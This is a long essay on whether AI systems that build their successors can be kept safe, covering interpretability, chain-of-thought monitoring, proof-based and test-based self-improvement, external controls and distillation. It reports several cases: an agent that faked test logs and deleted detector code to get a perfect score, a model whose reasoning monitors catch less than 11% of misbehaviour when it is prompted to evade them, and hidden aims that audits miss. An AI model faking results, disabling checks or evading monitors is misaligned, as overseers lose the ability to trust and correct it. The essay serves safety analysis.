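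Even these results may be too optimistic, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily tools could find the quirk still varied widely. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and generally much harder still when the model had picked it up from another model's outputs. This last result is especially relevant to AI that builds AI, since such a system could easily train its successor on its own outputs.

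Gurnee and colleagues found more encouraging signs in two models trained to misbehave. The J-lens gave the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit its graders' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. But these behaviours were planted too, and the researchers already knew about them. Nobody has shown that auditors can reliably find an aim that developed on its own in a capable model that hides it.

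### Written reasoning as a partial window

A reasoning model's "chain of thought" is the series of steps it writes out. Pachocki explains that these steps can be informative if developers reward only the result, because training then gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI has therefore tried not to train on the reasoning, and has mainly counted on monitoring it to check how its models generalise.

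OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports a substantial fall in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning. OpenAI used a second model as the monitor and showed it Astra's reasoning, Astra's actions, or everything. The monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score 0.

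For most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. In some tests on health questions, the researchers' changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of those changes. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, though in one test only because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily.

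OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) plays down the results by noting that they come largely from adversarial tests, in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. This is a fair point about evasion, but monitorability also fell in tests without that instruction. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

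Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. It scored 60.9% on OpenAI's tests of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol at matched lengths, according to the news site Forkast. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, monitors reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide its working inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning. That limit becomes less reassuring as the range of such tasks grows.

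People disagree about how much of this is due to Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues said that the first news report on this had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which increased during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right, avoiding the technique wouldn't be enough to keep future models readable.

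### How its developers made it

The test here is whether a second team could rebuild the system from its records and trace a behaviour to the data or training step that produced it. This is feasible for some small models. OLMo2-1B's entire training pipeline and data are public, which allowed Szablewski and colleagues to rerun one stage of the training with altered examples and study the resulting models.

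Outsiders can't judge how much of the leading commercial systems can be understood. The system card for Astra covers its data and training in three short paragraphs and doesn't name a single dataset. OpenAI has the records, but even these don't establish why the model behaves as it does. The company is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, which would rule out one explanation.

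This kind of opacity could also increase inside the companies. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes most of the code the company merges. Staff can inspect that code, but any part nobody reads remains opaque in practice. A developer that wants to claim it knows how it made a successor should record which parts of the work people reviewed.

### Can interpretability catch up?

The case for optimism is that researchers have made fast progress on a young problem. In 2022, they traced one simple behaviour to a mechanism with over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, but left other parts of the network unexplained. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that its authors' newer method finds mechanisms orders of magnitude simpler. Larger models also aren't less readable in every way. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept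 tended to appear in the J-lens more often in larger Claude models when they told the models to hold it in mind.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions whether a terabyte-sized model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A one-kilobyte explanation, roughly a paragraph, would be a billion times smaller than the model. This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a safety analyst doesn't need one, because whether a successor is hiding something is a narrow question whose answer could fit in a sentence.

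The more serious worry is that each successor reopens the gap in understanding. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on written reasoning. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with communication and tool use, which developers do have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They are also getting smarter without writing any reasoning down. All three come from making models more useful or more capable, so they will probably continue. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* gives a "very high" chance that monitoring written reasoning will be unable to do its present job within a year. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that this monitoring "has no good substitute now".

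Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, perhaps by training monitors that read activations as well as text. That could work, but the tools have to keep pace with the models. If confirming that a tool works on a new model takes six months, and a successor arrives every three months, the tool is confirmed only once the model is two generations old. AI could speed up research on the tools, but people would then be relying on one AI system's account of another. Under Drexler's first condition, it makes sense to plan for the gap between tools and models to reopen, and to treat any tool as unproven on a new model until someone has tested it on that model.

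### What an analyst can relax

The evidence supports a different grade for each kind of opacity:

| What people want to know | Grade in late 2026 | What an analyst can relax |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knows | Partly open | Signs of knowledge that the system shouldn't have can count as evidence of a leak |
| How it computes its answers | Mostly closed | Very little, beyond the few mechanisms that researchers have traced |
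| What it is aiming at | Mostly closed, especially if the system conceals it | Auditors can reject a system when they find a bad aim, but can't approve one because they found nothing |
| How its developers made it | Largely open to the developer, mostly closed to outsiders | The developer can treat the training process as known, though not what the system learned |

An AI system can pass an audit and still have a dangerous hidden aim. Suppose that 10% of candidate successors have such an aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds these aims 58% of the time, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, a candidate that passes has about a 4.5% chance of having one. At 22%, the average success rate on the hardest models in that study, the chance is about 8%. Each further successor would add a risk of this kind. An audit lowers the risk, so it is worth doing, but a developer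 that relies on it also needs safeguards that don't depend on seeing the system's internals.

Being able to read part of a system's activity could eventually justify relaxing one more assumption, that the system can work out a complicated plan without leaving a readable trace. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the activity that the J-lens reads, Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems requiring several unwritten steps fell to near zero. If elaborate scheming depends on the same activity, monitors might catch it there. Nobody has shown that this works on a capable system that is trying to avoid detection. Developers would also have to avoid training models to produce innocent-looking readings, for the same reason that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning.

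## Sorting safety strategies by what they need to know

Most proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on knowing something about the system. Drexler's four conditions deny people some kinds of knowledge and leave them others, so an analyst can sort the proposals before working any of them out in detail:

1. Complete the sentence "This system is safe to use because ..." for the strategy in question.
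2. List the facts that the reason depends on, and how people would learn each of them.
3. Strike out the strategy if the conditions deny people one of those facts.
4. Write down what would restore it, since the real situation may turn out to be easier than the assumed one.

Listing the facts is the hard part, because it is easy to overlook one. For example, "We will switch the system off if it misbehaves" requires a switch and people who can recognise misbehaviour in time. If the misbehaviour is a concealed plan, they would have to see inside the system. "We will switch the system off after an hour, whatever it is doing" is a cruder rule, but it needs only a clock besides the switch, so people can apply it even when the system is opaque.

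When an analyst sorts strategies this way, some fall into more than one category. Auditing for bad aims has two rows in the table below, because an audit can justify rejecting a system but not approving one.

| Strategy | What people must know | Condition that removes it | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a change only after proving that it helps | A formal description of the system, its surroundings and what counts as helping | Opacity, and the missing solution if "helping" has to include safety | A readable design and a formal definition of a good outcome |
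| Have each system prove that its successor is safe | That the successor reasons soundly towards the same goals | Opacity | A readable successor and a way round Löb's theorem |
| Build AI from transparent components | How to make such components capable enough to use | The missing solution | A finished theory, in time to use it |
| Allow only safe kinds of self-modification | Which changes are safe | Opacity | An understanding of what each change does |
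| Approve a system because an audit found no bad aim | That the audit would have found one | Opacity | Tools that reliably find concealed aims |
| Give a strong agent safe long-range goals | How to specify such goals and instil them | The missing solution | A working theory of control |
| Leave the technology unused | That everyone else will do the same | Pressure to apply AI | An agreement that people can enforce |
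| Reject a system when an audit finds a bad aim | That the finding is real | None | Nothing needed |
| Test how a system behaves | Its results, and how far they carry over to real use | None, though opacity weakens it | A theory of how the system generalises |
| Control what a system receives, keeps and can use | What the developer put in and connected | None | Nothing needed |

Recursive improvement doesn't by itself rule out any of these strategies, but what people learn about one system may be false of its successor.

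The strategies that remain are those people could carry out under the four conditions, though they may still fail. The sort also depends on who does it, because a developer knows what data it used, while an outsider usually has to take the developer's word for it.

### Proof before change

The most demanding strategy is to allow an AI system to rewrite itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design for such a system, naming it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The search program systematically tries out pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved that

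expected utility of switching now > expected utility of keeping the current code

Utility here could be the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, minus a penalty for the computing it uses. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose a rewrite raises expected utility from 100 to 110, but the machine would later find one that raises it to 150, even after subtracting the reward lost by waiting. The value of keeping the current code is then 150, and the machine can't prove that it should switch. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, meaning that the machine doesn't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a large one.

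The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Some of the proofs it needs might be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the search program, which obviously saves more time than it takes to install if the machine will run for a long time.

All of this depends on axioms, the statements the machine assumes without proof. These must describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the reward for each outcome, the cost of each operation and the ways the environment might respond. The machine must also ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time or memory before proving many others. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because, he argues, if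 no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers constantly adopt useful changes that nobody has proved useful.

Proving that a change is useful also doesn't prove that it is safe. If the reward axioms leave out something people care about, the machine can prove that a rewrite is optimal, make it, and then do terrible damage. Using the design as a safety strategy would require writing a definition of safety into the axioms, and under Drexler's fourth condition nobody has a fully adequate definition.

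### Why a system can't simply trust its successor

Even with the right axioms, a system that builds successors would need a reason to trust them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set up the problem in the most straightforward way, they ran into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

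The obstacle comes from a theorem in logic. Take a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T can prove P". It seems harmless for T to contain a statement of confidence in itself, such as □P → P, meaning "if T can prove P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that T can prove this statement only when it can already prove P. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose T can prove □P → P.
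2. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T can prove L, then P", or □L → P.
3. If T can prove L, it can also prove □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can reproduce. From L and □L together, T can prove P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove □L → □P.
4. Combining this with the supposition in step 1, T can prove □L → P.
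5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L. Step 4 then gives it a proof of P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove even this small part of its own reliability.

For example, a parent AI wants to build a successor to run a chemical plant. The successor will take an action, such as opening a valve, only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent also reasons in T, and wants to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. Since the successor acts only on proofs, the parent only needs to get from "T can prove that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can take that step only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself. The parent would therefore have to check every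 action in advance, and if it could do that, it would have little need for a more capable successor.

The parent could get around this by reasoning in a stronger system, T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. It could then trust a successor that reasons in T, but that successor could trust only successors that reason in a weaker system. A parent that starts with ten such assumptions stacked up can approve a line of at most ten successors, each with one assumption fewer than the one before, so this is a poor basis for open-ended improvement.

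The obstacle may matter less than it first appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. If this work succeeds, it will remove the logical objection to letting a system vouch for its successor.

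Opacity would remain, and I think it is much the larger problem for anyone applying Drexler's framework.

### Nothing readable to prove things about

An opaque network is, in a literal sense, completely specified. Its weights are a list of numbers, and a computer could check a proof about them without anyone understanding what they represent. Some of these proofs are easy. For example, if a network's last step maps every value into the range from 0 to 1, its output will be in that range whatever the weights are.

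More interesting properties are hard to state. To prove that a successor will never help make a poison, someone would have to define "poison" and "help" in terms of the network's numbers, or describe the outside world formally enough to follow every output to its consequences. Neither is possible when nobody can tell what the network's numbers stand for.

MIRI illustrates this with a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to model the world, predict what each plan would lead to and pick the plan that leads to the most diamond. To compare plans, it has to find the carbon atoms in its predictions. Researchers know in principle how to find good models by trying every possible program and keeping those that fit the observations, but the resulting models are opaque. They predict the computer's sensor readings but don't show where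 the carbon is. If the program instead chose plans that led to a high score on some measuring device, the best plan might be to tamper with the device.

MIRI concluded that a highly reliable AI system would need at least some components that people built from the ground up for safety and transparency. It hoped to lay the theoretical foundations early, as Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1950, Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess, and practical programs later relied on his ideas even though none could carry out the full calculation.

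This is a good case for doing the research, but the strategy doesn't suit Drexler's situation, where by assumption AI can already build better AI and the theory isn't finished. The timing in MIRI's own example is discouraging, since Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper. But strategies like this one could change the conditions that rule them out, and some of the research in the table's last column could help do that.

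Restricting what a system may change about itself requires a deep understanding of self-improvement, according to Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He said in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, that the understanding needed to block even one specific kind of modification would probably be enough to solve the whole problem. He preferred instead to have the parent system do some of the reasoning about safety and to find ways of trusting that reasoning. If the systems are opaque, this means trusting one unreadable system's account of another.

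Proof still has a smaller role, because people can prove things about the ordinary software around an opaque system. For example, they can prove that a program passes on only the words "yes" and "no". Such a proof doesn't depend on the system's knowledge or goals.

### Testing in place of proof

The obvious alternative to proving that a change helps is to try it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this. It produces coding agents, each consisting of a language model and some Python code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The model is frozen, so an agent can rewrite only the Python. The researchers started with a single agent that could run commands and edit files, then repeated these steps:

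1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The program tests the new agent on a set of programming problems.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

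After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairs to real software, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. They also helped when the agent ran on a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved code solved 59.5%.

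Keeping the weaker agents helped. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on its latest version did worse. When the researchers had the original agent make every change, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' improvements apparently made them better at improving themselves.

This falls well short of Drexler's first condition because the underlying model never changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also rewrite its own training code and update the model. Their experiment is more useful for judging what happens when tests replace proofs.

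Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that sometimes wrote a fake record of running tests on its code and passing them, when it had run none. The record became part of the text the agent was working from, so it later treated its changes as tested. The researchers gave the system the task of fixing this, with a maximum score of 2. They added special markers to the record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the record.

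One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

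A developer who chose an agent by score alone would have chosen the one that cheated. The researchers caught it because the system records every change, and this change was a few lines of Python that anyone with some experience could read. If the agent had changed its weights instead, the record would have contained many slightly different numbers. Developers can still test an opaque system, but they can't check the tests by reading its changes.

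*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, finds that more capable models exploit flaws in the measures used to judge them in more sophisticated ways, so it would be risky to assume that better systems will cheat less. Tests can also mislead without any attempt at deception. MIRI cites a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the winning designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of producing its own. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless its programmers had thought to include radio reception.

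Later work has changed how these systems choose what to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, in which a rewrite has to be good for all the rewrites that follow. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems called Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure for making modifications. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't change the program that selected parents and maintained the archive. Making that program editable may speed up progress, but people could no longer rely on it to stay the same.

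### Controls that work from outside

Drexler returned to opaque systems in a long 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people can constrain AI systems "without insights into their internal representations", and listed six ways of doing so:

- **Knowledge metering** controls and records the information that a system receives.
- **Distillation** limits how much information a system can hold by making it smaller.
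- **Checkpoint/restart** returns a system to a saved state, so that it doesn't keep what it saw during a task.
- **Focused curricula** train specialists, each for one domain.
- **Composition** combines specialists to do work that none of them could do alone.
- **Optimisation pressure** rewards a system for doing its task with as few resources as possible.

The first of these works because a system can't use information it never had and can't work out. Inference makes it hard to say exactly what a system could work out, but there are still limits. Drexler's example is that nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit also holds for groups of systems, because if none of them has a piece of information, none can pass it to another, even in a code that people can't read. Unlike most safety arguments, this one would hold just as well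 for a system that was trying to defeat it, provided that the developer really did keep the information out.

That proviso is hard to meet. A developer that trains a model on more text than its staff could read has a record of what it used, but may not know what the text contains. Outsiders often don't even know which datasets the developer used.

Optimisation pressure is a less reliable control. Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a limited task makes it less dangerous, contrary to a common worry. A design that is excellent for one purpose has no room for others, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. If using compute carries a penalty, optimisation should strip out any ability that doesn't help with the task.

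This can go wrong because optimisation keeps any ability that raises the total score, including an ability to cheat. Say a developer scores a system on its task and subtracts 1 point for each unit of computing it uses. An ability that uses 5 units and adds nothing to the task score lowers the total by 5, so optimisation removes it. If the same ability helps the system fool the scorer and gain 8 points, the total rises by 3, and optimisation keeps it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, got a perfect score by cheating.

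Commercial AI products have also become more general than the kind of system Drexler described. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. Leading developers now sell single models that can translate, write software and answer questions about health, so almost nothing is off-task for these models. Developers could still train narrow systems, but the optimisation companies do for their own reasons won't produce them automatically.

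The same change weakens another of Drexler's suggestions, which he describes as a kind of mind reading. If an AI system has to call separate services for different parts of its work, people can learn what it is doing by watching which services it calls, without understanding the systems at either end. A system that organises food production would have good reason to call a service for preparing meals, but a call to one for making nerve poisons that could go into food should set off an alarm. When one model knows about both cookery and chemistry, there may be no call to watch. The method still works for things the model has to get from outside, such as files, money and laboratory equipment.

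### Does improvement have to happen inside one system?

In the 2019 report for the institute, Drexler points out that AI research already improves AI through many loosely connected activities: people find new methods, build components, train systems, test them and use the results in the next round. AI can take over these jobs one at a time. When it has taken over nearly all of them, the technology will be improving recursively, even if no single system is improving itself. Drexler thinks the classic picture of recursive improvement, in which a single agent rewrites its own mind out of sight, is wrong. If that picture is right, controls on inputs and resources would have little to act on once the process began.

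He also argues that developers would have little reason to confine the process to one opaque agent. Before an AI system could turn itself into something that outwits everyone, it would need to be very good at AI development. Its owners could use that skill openly to speed up their existing research, and they could still test components separately, compare rival designs and have one system review another's work. With a single opaque agent, they would lose these advantages and offer customers nothing desirable that wasn't available otherwise.

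The available evidence about Anthropic in 2026 mostly supports the first part of this. AI there mainly assists human researchers, and progress still comes from many separate experiments, merged changes and training runs, which leave records. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which its makers call self-improving, depended on an outside program to choose parent agents, run tests and keep the archive.

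Other parts of Drexler's picture fit current AI less well. He wanted to separate AI products from the process that develops them, but Anthropic sells Claude and also uses it to write most of its code, so a flaw in the product is also a flaw in the development process. His assumption that skill at AI development will come before more dangerous abilities also looks less certain, because today's models learn programming and a lot about the world in the same training.

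People may also fail to inspect a process that is open to them. If Anthropic's staff spent as long on review as they did before the eightfold rise in merged code, each line got, on average, an eighth as much review time. Drexler thinks basic research needs very little human intervention because its results don't affect the world directly. That is hard to accept if the AI doing the building might be unreliable, because a flaw introduced during research can end up in every system that uses the result.

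Drexler accepts that an open process has its own danger, because services that can build any kind of AI would make unsafe agents easier to build. He expects someone to build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

His claim is therefore best read as describing an option that developers have and can lose. An analyst can check whether a developer still has that option, and doesn't need to read any model's internals to do so. The system that makes the improvements shouldn't be able to edit the tests, the rules for choosing which successor to keep, the records of what changed or the saved states that people would return to. The analyst can check most of this from access permissions and logs, provided that people, or software they have reason to trust, control the permissions.

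## Having the AI build the smallest system that can still learn

Limiting what people teach a system achieves little if the system already knows a great deal, and today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone gives them a task. Drexler therefore wanted to begin with a system that knows almost nothing but learns at a superhuman level. People couldn't design such a learner by hand, but under his first condition they already have AI that can build AI, so they can ask it to build a small system.

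### The improvement operator

Drexler writes the request as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smarter)) → smarter-AI

The base-AI rewrites the object-AI to produce a third system that is more intelligent than the object-AI. This is how people usually imagine recursive improvement. The metric consists of the tests that the new system must pass and the quantity to improve.

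The second form changes one word:

Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller-AI

Now the base-AI makes the object-AI smaller while keeping its performance adequate. For example, if the tests cover only translation from French into German, the base-AI can remove everything the object-AI has learned about Spanish.

The third form is the one Drexler's strategy depends on:

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

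The initial AI is both the builder and the starting point. The tests now measure learning. The product has to pass a broad range of them after studying suitable curricula, and it has to be capable of recursive improvement, like the system that built it. Within those requirements, it should be as compact as the initial AI can make it. The initial AI produces a separate system rather than editing itself, so Drexler sees no special problem of self-modification here.

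### What "smallest" means

Minimum description length comes from statistics, where the job of a description is to account for some data:

total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data once the hypothesis is known

A hypothesis that memorises every accident in the data is long, and one that explains nothing leaves all the data still to describe. The best one balances the two lengths. Drexler treats performance as a condition instead, so his version amounts to this:

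minimise L(S), provided that S, after studying curriculum i, scores at least tᵢ on test i, for every i

L(S) is the length of system S's description in bits, and tᵢ is a pass mark. The curricula don't count towards L(S), so the builder can leave out anything a curriculum supplies, but has to keep whatever the system needs in order to learn from it.

In theory, L(S) could be the length of the shortest program that runs S on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes two well-known problems with such measures. They depend on which machine one chooses, and no procedure can compute them. So nobody could show that a given learner is the smallest possible. Drexler claims only that the learner is the most compact one the initial AI could build within its resources.

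Drexler thinks Turing machines are the wrong choice in practice. He suggests writing the description in a high-level programming language, perhaps with a library of ready-made algorithms that the description can refer to by position. With 1,024 algorithms in the library, each reference takes 10 bits, however long the algorithm is. This also makes the library a good place to hide unwanted knowledge, since a reference to an entry containing a map of Europe would also take only 10 bits. The developer should fix the library in advance, keep such knowledge out of it and prevent the builder from adding to it.

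### How the procedure would work

Drexler describes the operation and its result without giving a detailed protocol. A developer might carry it out like this:

1. Choose the criterial tasks, which are the tests that the product must pass. Give each one a curriculum, a limit on learning time and a pass mark.
2. Have the initial AI build the smallest system it can that passes them.
3. Measure the product and test it with software that the initial AI can't edit. Teach fresh copies the curricula, including some that the builder never saw.
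4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until further attempts save very little.
5. Teach the product general lessons about how to learn, and record everything in them. Drexler calls the result an "expanded learner", ready for training in a specialty.

The first step largely determines what the product keeps. Suppose one test gives the system an hour to learn English and then some physics from an English textbook. A system that starts with no vocabulary will probably fail, so the builder has to keep the vocabulary. If the test allows a month, the builder can remove it. A test of predicting people's behaviour would likewise favour a product that already has a detailed model of people.

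Drexler expects a minimal learner to retain knowledge within the formal sciences, which are mathematics, computer science, logic, statistics and systems science. Some of this knowledge may be only implicit. The learner should not retain facts that could have been otherwise, including most of biology and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. Such facts are also hard to recover without new information. Drexler points out that a system asked to guess a vocabulary couldn't know whether to guess Chinese, English or Klingon.

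The knowledge left in the smallest system could still matter for safety. To improve AI, a system has to understand how training and testing work, or be able to work it out quickly. It might not know who its developers are, but it could still know in general what a test is.

### What the size measure removes

The figures in this example are invented. Say a language has 50,000 words, and the system needs 40 bits to store each one:

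50,000 × 40 = 2,000,000 bits = 250 kilobytes

The developer can teach the words later, so the builder saves 250 kilobytes by dropping them. Other contents do better or worse:

| Content | Invented size | Needed to pass? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of 50,000 words | 2,000,000 bits | No, the curriculum supplies it | Removed |
| Detailed plan for entering a particular data centre | 200,000 bits | No | Removed |
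| General method of learning from examples | 100,000 bits | Yes | Kept |
| Tendency to behave differently when untested | 300 bits | No | May survive |

A perfect builder would also remove the last item, because it takes up space and doesn't help. But a real search stops before the result is perfect. If the finished learner is 10 megabytes (80 million bits) and within 0.1% of the smallest possible size, it can contain up to 80,000 unnecessary bits. That is far too few for the vocabulary but enough for more than 260 tendencies of 300 bits each.

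The example also supports Drexler's point that distillation will tend to remove specific plans for acting in the outside world, because such plans have to contain a lot of information about that world. But a vague tendency contains hardly any such information, so it may survive distillation. A system that kept the tendency could make new plans once people had taught it enough, so people would still need to control what it learns after distillation.

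### If the builder doesn't cooperate

Drexler argues that building a compact general learner needn't conflict with anything an AI wants, even if it wants to become more intelligent. An AI that can build AI could also build a compact system that learns chess, or one that learns to beat IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Building a compact general learner is the same kind of task.

That is a reasonable answer for a builder that simply does the tasks people give it. Even such a builder might score well without doing what people meant, as when one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents disabled a detector. Here it might reduce the measured size by moving knowledge into the library, or produce a system that recognises the test curricula and can't learn anything else. Testing on curricula the builder never saw would help expose the second problem.

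A builder with plans of its own is a harder case, because it could use the leftover space to make a learner that passes every test and also serves those plans. Drexler suggests restarting the improvement process from an earlier, harmless saved state and inserting distillation steps along the way. This avoids the hostile builder instead of defeating it, and whether it works depends on an assumption about the order of events.

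### Plans hidden in useful parts

A hostile system might also hide a plan inside parts it needs for its work, so that nobody could remove the plan without breaking the system. Drexler answers that the builder can instead make new, compact structures that do the same job and throw the old ones away. He adds that "needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded".

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) supports this idea. The paper studies unlearning, which means training a model to lose a capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained language models with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the capability to remove. In a second setting, they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

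The researchers first tested an ideal case. They trained a model that had learned both languages to imitate a model that had never seen the Korean documents, until the two behaved almost identically. Then they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps. The imitator learned Korean much faster, so the knowledge had still been in its weights even though its behaviour no longer showed it. When the researchers trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it.

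The result mostly held when the teacher was a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Copying its behaviour into a new network transferred the wanted skills and left most of the hidden ones behind. Doing this from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network and repairing it:

starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old network to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns from the undamaged one's outputs. More damage made the removed skill harder to recover but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing and labels on only 0.01% of the training data. On the larger model Gemma-2-2B, it also made removal more robust on a test of knowledge relevant to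 biological and cyber weapons, but the model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%. The researchers suspect that they trained the model too little after the damage.

This is good evidence for Drexler's reply, because the new network lost things that nobody had located in the old one. The experiment differs from his proposal because the developers knew what they wanted to remove and trained the teacher not to show it, whereas a hostile system wouldn't tell them about its hidden plan. The new networks also weren't smaller than the old ones.

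Ordinary distillation usually trains a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs, so that the small model keeps the large one's knowledge and most of its abilities at a lower cost. Drexler instead wants the product to lose the builder's knowledge, and he judges it by what it can learn later. His product doesn't have to imitate anyone. If the builder still uses its own outputs to train the product, those outputs may pass on other traits along with the builder's skills.

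### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such experiments work. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some experiments, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal far more often than it did before this training.

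In the original study, this worked when the teacher and student shared a base model but failed when they had different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained the result mathematically. If two networks start with the same weights and the first changes slightly, training the second on the first's outputs moves the second's weights in a similar direction. This can happen even when the outputs are unrelated to the change.

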